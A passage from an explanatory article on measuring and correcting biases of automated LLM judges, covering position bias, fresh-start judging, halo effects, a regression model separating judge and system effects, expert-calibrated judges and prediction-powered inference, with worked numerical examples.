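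A single offset corrects the judge's average score but not its errors on particular essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher towards strong essays than towards weak ones, and on another set the opposite was true. An offset estimated from average essays would therefore overcorrect at one end of the scale and undercorrect at the other.

### Both orders, and a fresh start for each item

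A simple remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, Park and colleagues counted the pair as a tie, worth half a win to each side. Suppose a judge picks answer A 70 percent of the time when A comes first and 50 percent of the time when it comes second. A's expected share of the wins is then (0.70 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or 60 percent, compared with 70 percent if A always came first.

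Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of runs. Randomizing the order, as suggested earlier for human raters, requires no extra runs but makes the verdict on any single pair noisier. Neither method removes a preference for a feature of the answer itself, such as its length.

To remove the influence of earlier items, developers can start a new conversation for each one. Temkit recommends this, and suggests mixing items likely to get "yes" with items likely to get "no" where separate conversations cost too much. Mixing works less well because even balanced histories made "no" more likely. The new conversation should also leave out earlier scores, since warning judges to disregard them did not reduce the shift. This would also prevent the situation in Wu's experiment, in which judges received a false record of their own choice.

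The same idea works within an item. When a judge scores several qualities at once, a good overall impression can raise all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli found that scoring each quality in a separate run roughly halved the unexplained correlation between them, from 0.31 to 0.16. (The audit's first comparison suggested that this effect was stronger in models than in trained people, but a fairer comparison on the same essays did not support that.)

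One possible drawback of a fresh start is that the judge has seen no other answers and so has no sense of their range, like the crowdworkers when they scored the first circle. A few scored examples would help the judge, as they help people, as long as every run uses the same ones.

### Separating the judge from the system

If an automated judge gives a system low scores, the system may be poor or the judge may be harsh. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression model from the UK government's AI Security Institute that estimates both effects at once. The model needs some answers scored by both a person and the automated judge.

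In its basic form, the model is

underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system.

The grader value is +1 for the automated judge and −1 for the person. With two systems, the system value can be +1 for A and −1 for B. The overall average is β₀, and the automated judge's scores differ from the person's by 2β₁. As in the Rasch model, thresholds then turn the underlying score into a mark from 1 to 10.

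Adding a grader × system term shows whether the judge treats the two systems differently. In this made-up example, ordinary averages are enough to illustrate this.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Automated judge | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

The judge's average is 1 point lower than the person's, so β₁ is −0.5. That alone would not affect the comparison, because it would lower both systems' scores equally. But the person puts A ahead by a point, and the judge rates the systems the same. The extra term captures this disagreement with a coefficient of −0.25, which is a quarter of the difference between the two leads. If the judge scored thousands more answers, it would still show no gap between the systems.

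One likely cause of disagreement between an automated judge and a person is that the judge favours text from its own model family. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 favoured translations by earlier versions of themselves more than human annotators or other judges did. Other statistical terms can test whether length affects the judge's scores, or whether the judge and the person disagree especially often on certain questions.

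Dubois and colleagues estimate a range for each effect, which reduces the risk of concluding too much from a small sample. If the whole range for the grader effect is close enough to zero, a developer can treat the judge and the person as equally severe on average. They demonstrate the method on simulated data, so it is not yet clear how many human scores a real evaluation would need. Estimating the extra term takes more data than estimating the judge's overall severity, because the term depends on a difference between differences.

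The model also cannot show which grader is right. In the table, the automated judge may have missed a real strength of system A, or the person may have liked A's style too much, and the coefficient would be the same either way.

### Training a judge to match experts

Developers can also try to prevent disagreement by building a judge around experts' standards. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed experts about how they assess AI-written news, turned their reasoning into written rules, and adjusted an automated judge until it reproduced the experts' labels. The experts' agreement on whether an answer was neutral had an alpha of 0.72, and the judge had an F1 of 0.86 against their consensus. The white paper reports that this approach did much better than a leading model without the adjustment.

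Forum AI builds such judges, so an independent test would be useful. The judge's F1 of 0.86 and the experts' alpha of 0.72 don't show that the judge agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not. If experts called 90 percent of answers neutral, a judge that called every answer neutral would have an F1 of about 0.95 and an alpha of about zero.

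### Correcting the average with a human sample

Even a biased judge can be useful if a developer knows how large its bias is. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the automated judge scores every answer and people score a random sample of the same answers. The difference between the two on the sample then corrects the judge's overall average:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + (human average on the sample − judge's average on the sample).

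Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of all answers. On the sample, it passes 78 percent and people pass 68 percent. The corrected estimate is

0.80 + (0.68 − 0.78) = 0.70.

The result is slightly higher than the human figure of 0.68 because the judge scored the sample a little lower than the full set. The judge's scores add information about the answers that no person read, but human ratings remain the standard.

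The gain depends on how well the judge follows the human verdicts from answer to answer. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers and people score 200 of them. The squared standard error is approximately

(variance of the judge's scores ÷ 10,000) + (variance of the human-judge differences ÷ 200).

| Method | Human and judge disagree on | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores only | – | ±6.5 points |
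| Corrected, good judge | 14% of the sample | ±5.1 points |
| Corrected, poor judge | 34% of the sample | ±8.0 points |

With the good judge, the 200 human scores are worth as much as about 330 on their own. With the poor judge, it would be better to ignore the judge and use only the human scores. Both judges have the same bias of 10 points, so the difference comes entirely from how scattered their errors are. (More refined versions of the method give a poor judge less weight.)

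The sample has to be random. If people check only answers that the judge marked as doubtful, the correction will apply only to those answers. A comparison between systems needs a random sample from each one, in case the judge's errors favour one of them. A new version of the judge also needs a new sample. In Sunkavalli's essay data, a similar correction with 100 human-scored essays for each version reduced a false drop of 133 points between two versions of Sonnet to almost zero on average, though a single correction could still be wrong by about 13 points in either direction.

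The method corrects averages, so it is better for estimating how often a chatbot gives safe answers than for deciding whether one particular answer is safe. It also depends entirely on the human scores being right. Call the true average T, the judge's bias j and the bias that the human raters share h. If the sample is large, the corrected average is

(T + j) + (h − j) = T + h.

Correcting an automated judge's scores against human ratings removes the judge's bias relative to the raters but leaves all of the raters' own bias. Suppose the true pass rate is 65 percent, but the raters put it at 70 percent and the judge at 80 percent. The correction removes 10 points of the judge's 15-point error, which leaves an estimate of about 70 percent. Collecting more scores from the same kind of rater does not remove the other 5 points.

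Raters should also score the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose seeing them moves the human pass rate from 68 to 73 percent, when the judge's rate on the same sample is 78. The corrected estimate then rises from 70 percent to 0.80 + (0.73 − 0.78), or 75 percent, and the judge appears to have half its real bias. Blind scoring prevents this, but detecting a bias the raters already share requires an outside check, such as medical answers with deliberately planted errors.
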